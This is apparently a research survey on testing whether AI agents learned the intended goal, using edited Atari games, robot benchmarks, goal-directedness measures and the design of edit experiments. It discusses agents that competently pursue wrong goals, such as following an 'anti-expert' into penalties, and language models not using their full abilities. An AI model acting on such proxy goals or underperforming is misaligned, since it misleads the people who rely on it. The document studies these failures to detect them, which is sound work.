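| Player | Pong: original | Pong: opponent stands still | Freeway: original | Freeway: cars stopped | Space Invaders: original | Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels |
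|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 27 | 0 | 4,173 | 475 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | 34 | 0.4 | 6,183 | 820 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 33 | 0 | 3,225 | 1,037 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 31 | 8 | 1,406 | 1,158 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 33 | 35 | 11,514 | 8,252 |
| People | −15 | −12 | 18 | 36 | 238 | 287 |

### The opponent in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) attributes the collapse in Pong to a shortcut. The opponent always follows the ball, so an agent can tell roughly how high the ball is by watching the opponent's paddle. This works until the opponent stops moving. Maps of the pixels that matter most to the agent do not reveal the shortcut, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

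The edited game is no harder for an agent that watches the ball, and may be easier, since the opponent may have further to go to reach the agent's next shot. In their 2024 experiments, Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO agents on the edited version from the start. Those agents scored 18.1, slightly more than the 16.0 scored by PPO agents trained and tested on the original. Agents trained on the original scored −12.6 on the edited version. PPO can therefore learn to play against this opponent, but training on the original game does not prepare it to.

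*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) used a related edit. Some of the agents received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and the edit removed the opponent from the list. Two kinds of agent received positions measured from a fixed point on the screen. Their scores fell from 18 in the original game to −20 and −19. Two others had the same networks but received positions relative to their own paddle. One went from 13 to 14, and the other stayed at 18.

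Such a network can therefore still play when an object is missing, and the agents that collapsed had probably depended on the opponent. The relative positions may have made the agent less likely to learn the shortcut, because they show directly whether the ball is above or below its paddle. Derstroff and colleagues also report an unchanged score for an agent that learned from pixels, but this edit leaves the opponent on the screen, so nothing changed for that agent.

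A more direct test would hold the opponent at several heights and record where the agent's paddle goes. If the agent's paddle stops level with the opponent instead of the ball, the agent is almost certainly following the opponent.

### Parked cars and shifted shields

The agents that scored 0 in Freeway had no moving traffic to avoid. But in training, a car near the chicken's path always moved on, so waiting for it was a sensible rule. An agent following that rule would wait behind a parked car until the game ended. If that is what happened, the agents were relying on a relevant feature, the position of the cars, but had learned a rule that fails when the cars never move.

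Delfosse and colleagues also tested a version with the cars stopped at the edge. MDQN scored 40 and PPO 39, both better than in the original game, while IMPALA fell to 11 and i-DQN still scored 0. The agents' scores evidently depend as much on where the cars stop as on whether they move. A tester who tried only one of these versions would reach the wrong conclusion about several of the agents.

When the shields in Space Invaders were moved by three pixels, DQN lost about 91% of its score above random play, while PPO lost only about 19%. DQN may have learned to fire from particular places, some of which the shields now blocked. Moving the shields by one pixel made no clear difference to PPO, IMPALA or i-DQN.

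### The comparison with people

To check that the edited games were not harder, Delfosse and colleagues had people play one variation of each of 15 games. They recruited players online and gave each person a single game. Each player practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the edited version for another 15. The final dataset includes 128 of the 160 people who completed the study, because the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing properly or had technical problems. One passage in the paper gives the number as 134 instead of 128.

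The researchers measured each player's change in performance as

change = ((S′ − R′) − (S − R)) / |S − R|,

where S and S′ are the player's scores on the original and edited versions, and R and R′ are the scores of an agent that acts at random. Random play in Pong scores −20.6 on both versions. PPO therefore went from 38.6 points above random play to 5.6, a loss of 85%. People went from 5.4 to 8.4, a gain of 55%, although this was only three points.

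People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15, and the other agents that learned from the screen did even worse. Judging by the published scores, one of IMPALA's ten losses is an artefact of the formula. Its score in Bowling rose from 45 to 62, but because the score for random play rose from 63 to 90, the formula gives a loss of 57%.

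The 15 variations were not a random sample either, because Delfosse and colleagues chose ones on which most agents did worse and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before. So the count of 10 out of 15 shows that such failures are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Derstroff and colleagues used a different set of ten variations, and their agent that learned from pixels lost only 7% of its performance. One of the ten was the Pong edit that this agent could not see.

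Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, provide broader evidence. They rewrote the games' code to edit features that the original games do not keep in memory, such as the ladder positions in Kangaroo. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games did worse on most variations, including simplified ones.

In the human tests, everyone played the edited version last, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Having half the players repeat the original game instead would have shown how much. Players also read a description of the game's aim, scoring and controls before they began, and they already knew what a parked car was, whereas no Freeway agent had seen one. The comparison shows that people can cope with these versions, but not that the agents' training contained enough information for them to do the same.

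Like the Procgen agents, these networks were each trained from scratch on a single game, so the comparison provides little evidence about today's most capable agents.

### Easier for people but not for the agent

Some simplifications remove the agent's source of reward. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the kangaroo's baby. The edited version has no monkeys or falling coconuts, so nothing blocks the kangaroo's path to her baby. People's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, while scores fell to almost zero for every kind of agent that learned from the screen.

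This looks like the failure in Pong, but training on the edited version gave a different result. PPO agents trained on Kangaroo without enemies also scored 0, as did agents trained on Donkey Kong without barrels. Both edits make the goal safer to reach but remove points that an agent could earn along the way. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the goal and so never learn that it brings a reward.

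The 2025 study says agents in Kangaroo prioritized killing enemies over rescuing the child, and treats this as misalignment with human goals. This is fair if the designers wanted a rescue. But the game rewarded punches, whereas in Pong the agent relied on a cue that merely coincided with reward. *JAXtari* warns that some edits change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes the results ambiguous. It recommends reporting simplifications separately from changes to the game's appearance, physics or rewards.

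### When the agent cannot read the screen

When an agent fails on a simplified task, added difficulty can't be the cause, but the unfamiliar image still could be. When Delfosse and colleagues changed the colour of the player's boxer to red in Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 and IMPALA's from 94 to −3. The fight was the same, so these agents had probably lost track of their own boxer.

An even smaller change can have this effect. Derstroff and colleagues trimmed part of the empty border, which shifted the picture within the frame. The objects kept their positions relative to one another, but PPO agents that learned from pixels lost 88% of their performance. These agents seem to have tied their responses to exact places on the screen. That is also a kind of shortcut, but it isn't evidence that they were following the wrong object.

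Giving the agent objects instead of raw pixels is one way to tell these problems apart. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) describes a method that blanks out every pixel that does not belong to an object. A PPO agent given only a mask of where the objects were scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the colour change. This supports the view that the colour had disrupted the other agents.

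In Pong, an agent could fail even with better perception. One network received a list of the objects instead of an image, but its score still fell from 19 to −20 when the opponent stood still. SCoBots, agents that choose actions with decision trees based on the objects, went from a score of 16 to 17 under the same change.

SCoBots lost less than 30% of their performance in nine of the 15 games. This may be partly because they started with lower scores. In Breakout, they scored 21 both before and after the edit, while the PPO agent that learned from pixels started at 391. Most changes to the rules of a game still caused large losses for all the object-based agents.

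### Moving objects on a robot's table

Researchers have found similar failures in robots that follow written instructions. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for tiny shifts in where the objects start.

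Zhou and colleagues' benchmark changes the objects' appearance, the objects' positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. The position test swaps pairs of objects. Of the three models tested, OpenVLA and π0 almost never succeeded after the swap, while π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks. In a separate test that moved objects by increasing distances, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed beyond about 0.4.

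The arm's movements are more revealing than these scores, and suggest that the models memorised a movement for each scene. When the researchers moved the object, the arm reached for the object's position in training. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm closed on empty air, and when they put alphabet soup in its place, the arm picked up the soup. The arm moved in almost the same way even when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

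Singh and Kanjilal (2026) explain in *RageVLA* why an average score can hide memorisation. OpenVLA scores 0.52 across the LIBERO-PRO tests but solves none of those that move the objects or change the task. A robot that repeats a memorised movement still passes when only the colours or wording change, because the same movement is still correct.

Singh and Kanjilal trained their own model on demonstrations with randomly placed objects, and gave it a list of the objects' positions as well as camera images. It scored 0.72 overall, compared with 0.53 for π0.5, the best earlier model. On the tests that moved objects or changed the task, it averaged 0.55, while six earlier models averaged between 0 and 0.11. These figures come from a single training run. They also overstate the model's lead on changed tasks, because scores on those tasks depend on which instruction the robot receives. When π0.5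 received its instructions from the same source as the new model, its score on changed tasks rose from 0.01 to 0.26, compared with 0.52 for the new model.

The researchers then tested whether their model was using the positions in its list. On one group of tasks, they shuffled the positions but left the camera images alone, and the model's success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. When they instead moved the target object by 28 cm, the model still succeeded 86.5% of the time. The model clearly depended on the list, although the success rate does not show whether the arm went to the shuffled positions or failed in some other way.

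Results are less extreme on LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark, which varies seven features, including the camera angle, lighting and object layout. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeds 84.6% of the time overall. The success rate of the model introduced in that paper dropped by 21.3 percentage points, to 67.3%, when the layout changed. The paper attributes the drop to a limited ability to adapt movements to unfamiliar positions.

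## Telling a wrong goal from a lost ability

When an agent fails after an edit, it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal, or it may no longer be able to do anything useful. Shah and colleagues showed both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every episode. It gets a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert partner sometimes visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it.

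When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its rewards.

The flipped view caused a capability failure, and the anti-expert revealed goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization can be much more harmful, because an agent that gets stuck or moves at random in this game usually scores 0 or 1, while an agent that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can keep losing points.

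### Two definitions

According to Shah and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when three things are true in the test setting:

- The model is capable of the intended task.
- Its behaviour does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does fit some other goal.

A model is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would be quick compared with training a new model from scratch. Tuning might mean changing the prompt or training the model a little more. The researchers call this definition provisional.

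Their simplest example is a program that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight by adding up the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night (1 or 0), each multiplied by a weight. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. From watching her choices, the program learns the weights 1, −5 and 2. Here is one of the choices it learned from:

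| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Price 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Price 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights favour the non-stop flight. But if all the flights are non-stop, the program will prefer expensive night flights, which Alice dislikes. Changing the weights would fix this, so the program is capable of booking the right flight and its mistake is goal misgeneralization. Failing to minimise the number of daytime flights would be a capability failure, because the program has no measure of them and no choice of weights would make it succeed.

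Nobody knows which numbers to change in a large neural network, so a tester would have to train it a little more and see how quickly it improves. But the extra training might teach the network the ability instead of revealing that it was already there.

It is also unclear whether the sphere agent could have found the correct order by itself. It showed that it could get around obstacles, but it did so while following its partner. A tester could remove the partner to find out.

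Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns a low reward in the test environment and its behaviour there looks more like that of a goal-seeking agent than that of a "device", which follows a fixed rule for responding to what it observes. Their definition does not require the agent to be capable of the intended task, so an agent that could not do that task but skilfully did something else would meet it, but would not meet the definition from Shah and colleagues.

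### Agents and devices

This comparison comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. They used Bayes' rule to calculate, from behaviour alone, the probability that a system is an agent or a device. Write τ for a trajectory, the sequence of positions and actions in one episode. Langosco and colleagues calculate how likely τ is under each description:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

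p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The sum for agents covers every possible goal R, and the sum for devices covers every possible device d. Each η term is a prior, the probability the observer gives a goal or device before seeing any behaviour.

The researchers tried this in a 20×20 grid, where a goal was a single square and every goal was equally likely. They assumed that an agent takes the best action for its goal apart from random mistakes, and averaged over all possible mistake rates. A device could see only what was directly in front of it and looked up its action in a table. The researchers generated the trajectories by rule to imitate four outcomes, rather than taking them from trained networks. In the results table, a smaller number means that the description predicts the trajectory better.

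| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Mostly wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If agents and devices are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives the following result for the trajectory that goes to the old position:

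P(agent | τ) = e^(−14.1) / (e^(−14.1) + e^(−30)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−15.9)) ≈ 0.9999999

The agent description predicts this trajectory about 8 million times better than the device description does. For the wandering trajectory, the same calculation gives 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. Rounding in the table can explain the difference from 0.0674. Going to the old position and going to the new one are both goal-seeking, so the calculation does not distinguish them, but the low reward does.

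The result also depends on which goals and devices the observer considers. Suppose a system in the ten-cell corridor walks from cell 4 to cell 10. The observer allows ten goals, one for each cell, and two devices, "always left" and "always right", and assumes no mistakes. One of the ten goals and one of the two devices predict this walk, so the probability that the system is an agent is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If the corridor had a bend, neither device could get round it, and the probability would rise to 100%.

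The calculation becomes impractical in larger environments because the observer has to work out the best policy for every possible goal. A 20×20 grid has at most 400 goals if each is a single square, but more than 10¹²⁰ if a goal can be any combination of squares. A device that responded to a video game would need a table entry for every possible screen. Langosco and colleagues add that choosing a useful prior over goals is generally hard.

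### Counting outcomes separately

A cheaper method is to count how often the agent reaches the intended goal, the proxy goal or neither. Suppose two agents each play 100 CoinRun levels with displaced coins:

| Agent | Got the coin | Reached the end without it | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 55 |

Agents A and B have the same score, but A usually runs past the coin and B usually dies or gets stuck. The invisible-coin test would then show how many of the 40 coins each agent collected by accident.

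It is best to count all three outcomes both with and without the edit. In their CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures on levels like those in training, and missed coins on levels with displaced coins. The first count can't show whether moving the coin also made the agent more likely to die or get stuck.

Runs in which the agent reaches neither goal need a closer look, because it may be pursuing a goal that nobody thought to list. But it is easy to invent a goal after seeing the behavior. For example, the sphere agent with the flipped view could be said to have the goal of staying near the top of the map, because it did that very well. Shah and colleagues guard against this by requiring a nearly optimal score on some non-trivial task.

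### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts an agent's actions. They compare the agent with model agents that pursue the goal at different levels of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. For a policy π and a goal U, the measure is

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[Σ (log π′(a | s) − log(1/n))],

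where π′ is one of the model agents, a is the action, s is what the agent observes and n is the number of possible actions. The sum covers all the agent's decisions.

For example, suppose a mouse has to choose between left and right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model agent does the same, so the measure is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

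A mouse that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always runs away from it both get the maximum of 0.69, because the cheese predicts their behaviour equally well.

This measure cannot tell a wrong goal from a lost ability. The mouse that goes the wrong way 20% of the time may have a poor sense of smell, or it may not care much about cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

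GD = (E[R_actual] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_able] − E[R_random])

Here R_actual is the agent's return, R_random is the return from random actions, and R_able is the return the agent would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, and a negative score means it did worse than random.

In one of their tasks, a language model gets three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of around 10%. To estimate R_able, the researchers gave the model a separate task in which it only had to estimate a block's height. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's averaged 17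 cm and the model's averaged 16.2 cm, GD would be (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, all of them now far behind the best. Most did not use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements when building something than when only estimating a height, and the building task's greater length did not explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

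The method assumes that a model tries harder on the short tests than on the full task. If a model is equally careless on both, the method underestimates its ability and therefore overestimates how goal-directed it is.

A low GD score also does not show what the model is pursuing instead. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could conflict with careful measurement. A tester who suspects a proxy goal could calculate GD for that goal too. When paired with the anti-expert, the sphere agent would have a negative score for visiting the spheres in the correct order and probably a high one for following its partner.

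### Wrong beliefs and vague goals

An agent can also have the right goal and plenty of skill but a mistaken belief about its new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments, which can be called A and B. It has learned exactly how well each one works for ordinary patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that only 40% of ordinary patients have. Two world models, X and Y, fit everything the system has seen but make opposite predictions about the new patients:

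| Treatment | Ordinary patients who recover (X and Y) | New patients who recover (X) | New patients who recover (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

The system will choose B if it has learned X and A if it has learned Y, with the same goal either way. The two world models make different predictions only for the 60% of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes, because the system has never seen how those patients respond at their new blood pressure.

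An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. The observer knows from the ordinary patients that at least 40% of the new patients would recover with B. At least 20% would recover with A, and as many as 80% could if the drug helped all the patients it affected. The observer therefore can't rule out A or, by similar reasoning, B.

Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of test is exact for edits that fix a variable at a known value. An observer is more likely to be able to rule out a decision if that value was common in training. If the observer and the system know only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer cannot rule out any decision. The same is true if the system pursues a proxy for recovery and the observer knows nothing about how that proxy relates to recovery.

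These results concern predictions about an environment in which nobody has watched the agent, so they are a good reason to make the edit and watch what the agent does. But they also make that behavior harder to interpret. A system that chose the worse treatment might still have had its patients' recovery as its goal. Similarly, the agents that kept collecting shields in Monster Gridworld may have wrongly expected the monsters to return.

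In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One reason they give is that goals can always be more specific. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or something to eat, and it may want it now or later.

Some of their questions about the mouse describe small edits. For example, they ask whether it would run after a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one, and whether it would still go for cheese it could only eat later. A tester can answer each of these questions by experiment. There will always be more of them, but an edit only has to distinguish between the explanations being compared.

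The objection about multiple agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the cheese, one may move away from it as a bluff, so the other has to reason about what its rival is thinking. The calculations soon become unmanageable. The sphere experiment avoids this problem because the partner's behaviour is fixed in advance, but many real agents deal with people and other agents that respond to what they do.

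### Maps and plans inside a language model

Evidence from inside a network might help to separate a wrong belief from a wrong goal. If an agent goes to the wrong square, such evidence might show where the network represented the goal. Arghal and colleagues looked for it in GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the key-and-door experiment, using probes. These are small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input).

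One probe, used to reconstruct the grid from activations recorded just before the model began to reason, correctly identified about 70% of the squares. Even in 15×15 grids, its predicted positions for the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, though it identified walls less reliably.

The researchers then worked out the best moves on these reconstructed maps. On average, 57.9% of the agent's moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map. The researchers concluded that many of the agent's mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

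That is plausible, but some wrong moves would also look right on a map with random errors. This is especially likely in an open grid, where two of the four moves are often equally good. The share fell from 88.4% in grids with few walls to 37.4% in mazes with only one route between any two squares. A comparison with randomly altered maps would show how much of the share is due to chance.

If the agent were acting on the reconstructed map, its moves should also fit that map better than they fit the real grid. But 82.5% of its moves were optimal on the map, compared with about 87% in the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they reduced the model's imprecise estimate of position to a single square. The fit improved when they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as optimal.

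Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves together. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. From the earlier activations, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But guessing is a weak baseline because routes often continue in the same direction for several steps. After reasoning, the accuracy of the reconstructed maps fell from 75% to 60%, which suggests that the activations now encoded less about the agent's surroundings and more about its next move.

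To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced some of its activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. Replacing activations in a single layer, where the probes had found the map, did not change them. Replacing every layer where the model reads the grid is much like showing it a different grid, so it reveals little about the map. The evidence was stronger for the cheese-maze network, where replacing a few channels at a single stage often changed the agent's direction.

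Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that probes can detect goals, because different networks may pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence against the probes in the grid experiment, because those probes read the activations of a single model. They also had an easier job, which was to find the goal square's location, not to detect whether the model's goal was to reach it.

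A probe could still help with a specific question, such as why GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a key when there was no door. If the probe detected a representation of a door in the model's activations, the model had probably misread the grid. If it didn't, an attraction to the key would be a more likely explanation. The tester would first need to test the probe on grids with and without doors, much as researchers check other interpretability tools by editing prompts.

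## How to design a set of edits

Moving a coin or removing a door tests one suspicion about an agent. When an agent's behaviour has several possible explanations, a tester can plan a set of edits that separates them in a few steps:

1. List the goals and shortcuts that could explain the agent's behaviour in training.
2. List the features of the environment that never varied in training.
3. Write down what each candidate explanation predicts under each possible edit.
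4. Choose the edits that divide the candidates best.
5. Combine those edits to find out whether the features interact.

Suppose engineers train a robot to carry a red mug from the left shelf to a tray. Every training scene also has a green bowl on the right shelf, slightly farther from the robot. The engineers want the robot to fetch mugs, but it would earn the same reward in these scenes by fetching the red object, the object on the left shelf, or the nearest object.

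### Listing the candidates

These candidates come from the features that distinguished the mug from the bowl in every training scene: its type, colour, shelf and distance from the robot. The wall behind the shelves also stayed the same colour, but the robot couldn't use that to choose between the two objects, so it doesn't add a candidate.

A tester can find more possible explanations for an agent's success by training another agent without one of its inputs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) mentions an audit in which a small robot model that couldn't read instructions came close to the best scores on LIBERO. A robot that scores well on those tasks could therefore be ignoring its instructions.

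It is best to write down the predictions before running any tests, because almost any behaviour can seem to fit some goal afterwards.

### Predictions and bits

The table shows which object the robot should fetch if each candidate is right.

| Edit | Red things | Mugs | Whatever is on the left shelf | Nearest object | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mug | Mug | Mug | Mug | 0 |
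| Swap the objects' places | Mug | Mug | Bowl | Bowl | 1.00 |
| Swap the objects' colours | Bowl | Mug | Mug | Mug | 0.81 |
| Move the right shelf closer than the left | Mug | Mug | Mug | Bowl | 0.81 |
| Paint the wall | Mug | Mug | Mug | Mug | 0 |

The last column is the information the tester can expect from one run. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates. If p is the total probability of the candidates that predict a particular outcome, then

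information = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum covers every possible outcome. With equal prior odds, each candidate has a probability of ¼. When the tester swaps the colours, one candidate predicts the bowl and three predict the mug, so the information is −(¼ log₂ ¼ + ¾ log₂ ¾), or 0.81 bits.

Swapping the places is the best first edit because it rules out two candidates whichever object the robot fetches. If it fetches the mug, the tester should swap the colours next, to distinguish "red things" from "mugs". If it fetches the bowl, the tester should move the right shelf closer, to distinguish "whatever is on the left shelf" from "nearest object". Either way, two edits provide the 2 bits needed to identify one of four candidates.

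These figures assume that the robot always acts according to its goal. If it picks up the wrong object in 10% of runs, swapping the places gives only 0.53 bits per run, so the tester has to repeat the test.

For larger problems, Amin and Singh analysed a rule that always chooses the environment that would eliminate the most remaining reward functions if the agent's behaviour were as uninformative as possible. They prove that this rule nearly matches the best possible plan if it can use more environments. For example, it needs about 46 environments (10 × ln 100) to come within 1% of what the best plan can guarantee with 10.

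The edit that provides the most information isn't always the most useful. Suppose the engineers only want to know whether the robot learned to fetch mugs. Swapping both the places and the colours puts a red bowl on the left shelf and a green mug on the right. This edit provides only 0.81 bits about the full list, but it answers their question in one step because only "mugs" predicts that the robot will fetch the mug. If they swap only the places and the robot fetches the mug, it could still be looking for red things.

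A scene with four objects could provide 2 bits in a single run. The tester could put a red bowl and a green mug on the right shelf, a blue plate on the left shelf and a yellow box next to the robot. But the robot has never had to choose among four objects, so a failure would be harder to interpret.

### Combining edits

Single edits can mislead if the robot weighs several features. Suppose it gives an object 4 points for being a mug, 2 for being red, 2 for being on the left shelf and 1 for being the nearest, then fetches the object with the most points.

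| Scene | Points for the mug | Points for the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Places swapped | 6 | 3 |
| Colours swapped | 7 | 2 |
| Right shelf closer | 8 | 1 |
| Places and colours swapped | 4 | 5 |

Judging by the three single edits, this robot seems to have learned to seek mugs. But the combined edit shows that it will leave a mug behind if the other object has enough of the mug's usual features.

Three edits have eight combinations, including the scene with no edits, so a tester can try them all. Ten edits have 1,024 combinations, so a tester might test only the 45 pairs.

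Some combinations of edits make no sense. In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues allow any mixture of changes to the objects, their positions, the wording and the surroundings, but do not combine these with changes to the task itself, because the resulting task could be impossible. They also found that a robot model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

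### Checking that an edit is valid

An impossible task reveals little about an agent's goal, so someone should first complete the edited task or write a program that does. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes AGNI, a system that edits tasks that language-model agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. AGNI keeps an edit only if a solution adapted to the change succeeds and the original solution fails. For the mug robot, a scripted arm that knows the mug's new position should succeed, and a replay of the old movement should fail.

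The instruction also has to remain true after an edit. When Singh and Kanjilal generated new scenes for their robot, they usually placed objects anywhere within its reach. But if the instruction mentioned "the bowl next to the plate", they moved things only slightly.

An edit that seems to change one feature may also change another. Swapping the objects moves the mug from the left shelf to the right one and also makes it the farther object, so this edit can't separate "whatever is on the left shelf" from "nearest object". To change only the mug's shelf, the tester would have to swap the objects and move the right shelf closer, so that the mug is still the nearest object.

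The edited task should be no harder than the original. Moving a mug to the right shelf, for example, might make it harder to grasp. People can test the difficulty themselves, as they did for the simplified Atari games, or the tester can train a reference agent on edited scenes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues knew that some of their test levels were unsolvable, so they used agents trained entirely on goal-separating levels to show how high a score was realistic.

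A control edit, such as painting the wall, should make no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that has several controls of this kind. It compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. It also includes changes with a known effect, to confirm that the test can detect one, and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as none. The number of runs matters for this threshold. If the robot succeeds in 90 of 100 runs with the old wall and 90 of 100 with the new one, the margin of error on the difference is still about 8 percentage points.

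### How many runs to do

Suppose a robot fetches the mug in 50% of unedited scenes and 70% of edited ones. The number of runs needed to detect this difference is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where δ is the difference, 0.2, and V measures the noise. The numbers in brackets set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. If the two sets of runs are independent, V is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.46, so the tester needs about 90 runs of each kind. The formula is approximate, and the table in MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 95.

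Sometimes the 50% is a fixed value, such as the rate for a robot that picks one of two objects at random. The tester then has only one rate to measure, and the method in NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives about 47 runs. Twenty runs would be too few, because a robot picking at random would fetch the mug 14 or more times in about 6% of 20-run experiments.

Using the same random seeds for edited and unedited runs can also reduce the number of pairs needed. Each pair has the same lighting, the same small variations in position and the same random errors in the arm's movements, so the results agree more often. If only 30% of pairs differ in result, V falls to 0.30 − 0.2², or 0.26, and about 51 pairs are enough. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they reduce noise without requiring more data, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024)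 provides a sample-size formula for paired tests of language models.

An edit can disrupt the pairing by accident. If it adds an object that uses up a random number, every later random number in the scene will be different. Giving each feature its own seed prevents this.

Finding out what a training method usually produces requires training several robots, because repeated runs of one robot only show what that robot learned. If one robot in five learns to fetch whatever is on the left shelf, a tester who trains three robots has a 51% chance of missing the problem. With ten robots, the chance falls to 11%. Delfosse and colleagues tested three trained agents of each kind for 30 episodes each. The 90 episodes for each kind give only three independent results about the training method, so an error bar that treats them as 90 would be too small.

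### What counts as a small change

Whether an edit is minimal depends on how the tester measures change. Suppose the robot's camera image has 65,536 pixels. The wall fills 40,000 of them, and each object fills 600.

| Edit | Pixels changed | Settings changed in the simulator | Should a robot that fetches mugs act differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint the wall | 40,000 | 1 | No |
| Swap the colours | 1,200 | 2 | No |
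| Swap the places | 1,200 | 2 | Yes |

Painting the wall changes the most pixels but the fewest settings. The Pong edit that freezes the opponent alters one number in memory and a few pixels at each step, but it changes how the opponent plays.

Counting settings also has a problem, because the count depends on how the programmer described the scene. For example, a training scene might have a red mug on the left and a green bowl on the right. A tester can turn this into a red bowl on the left and a green mug on the right with one change, by swapping the objects' shapes, or with two, by swapping their places and their colours.

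Two edits can rename the same number of commands but differ in how close the new names are in meaning to the old ones. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes tests that rename the commands available to language-model agents without changing what the commands do. One version uses synonyms, which stay close in meaning, and the other uses meaningless labels such as z1.

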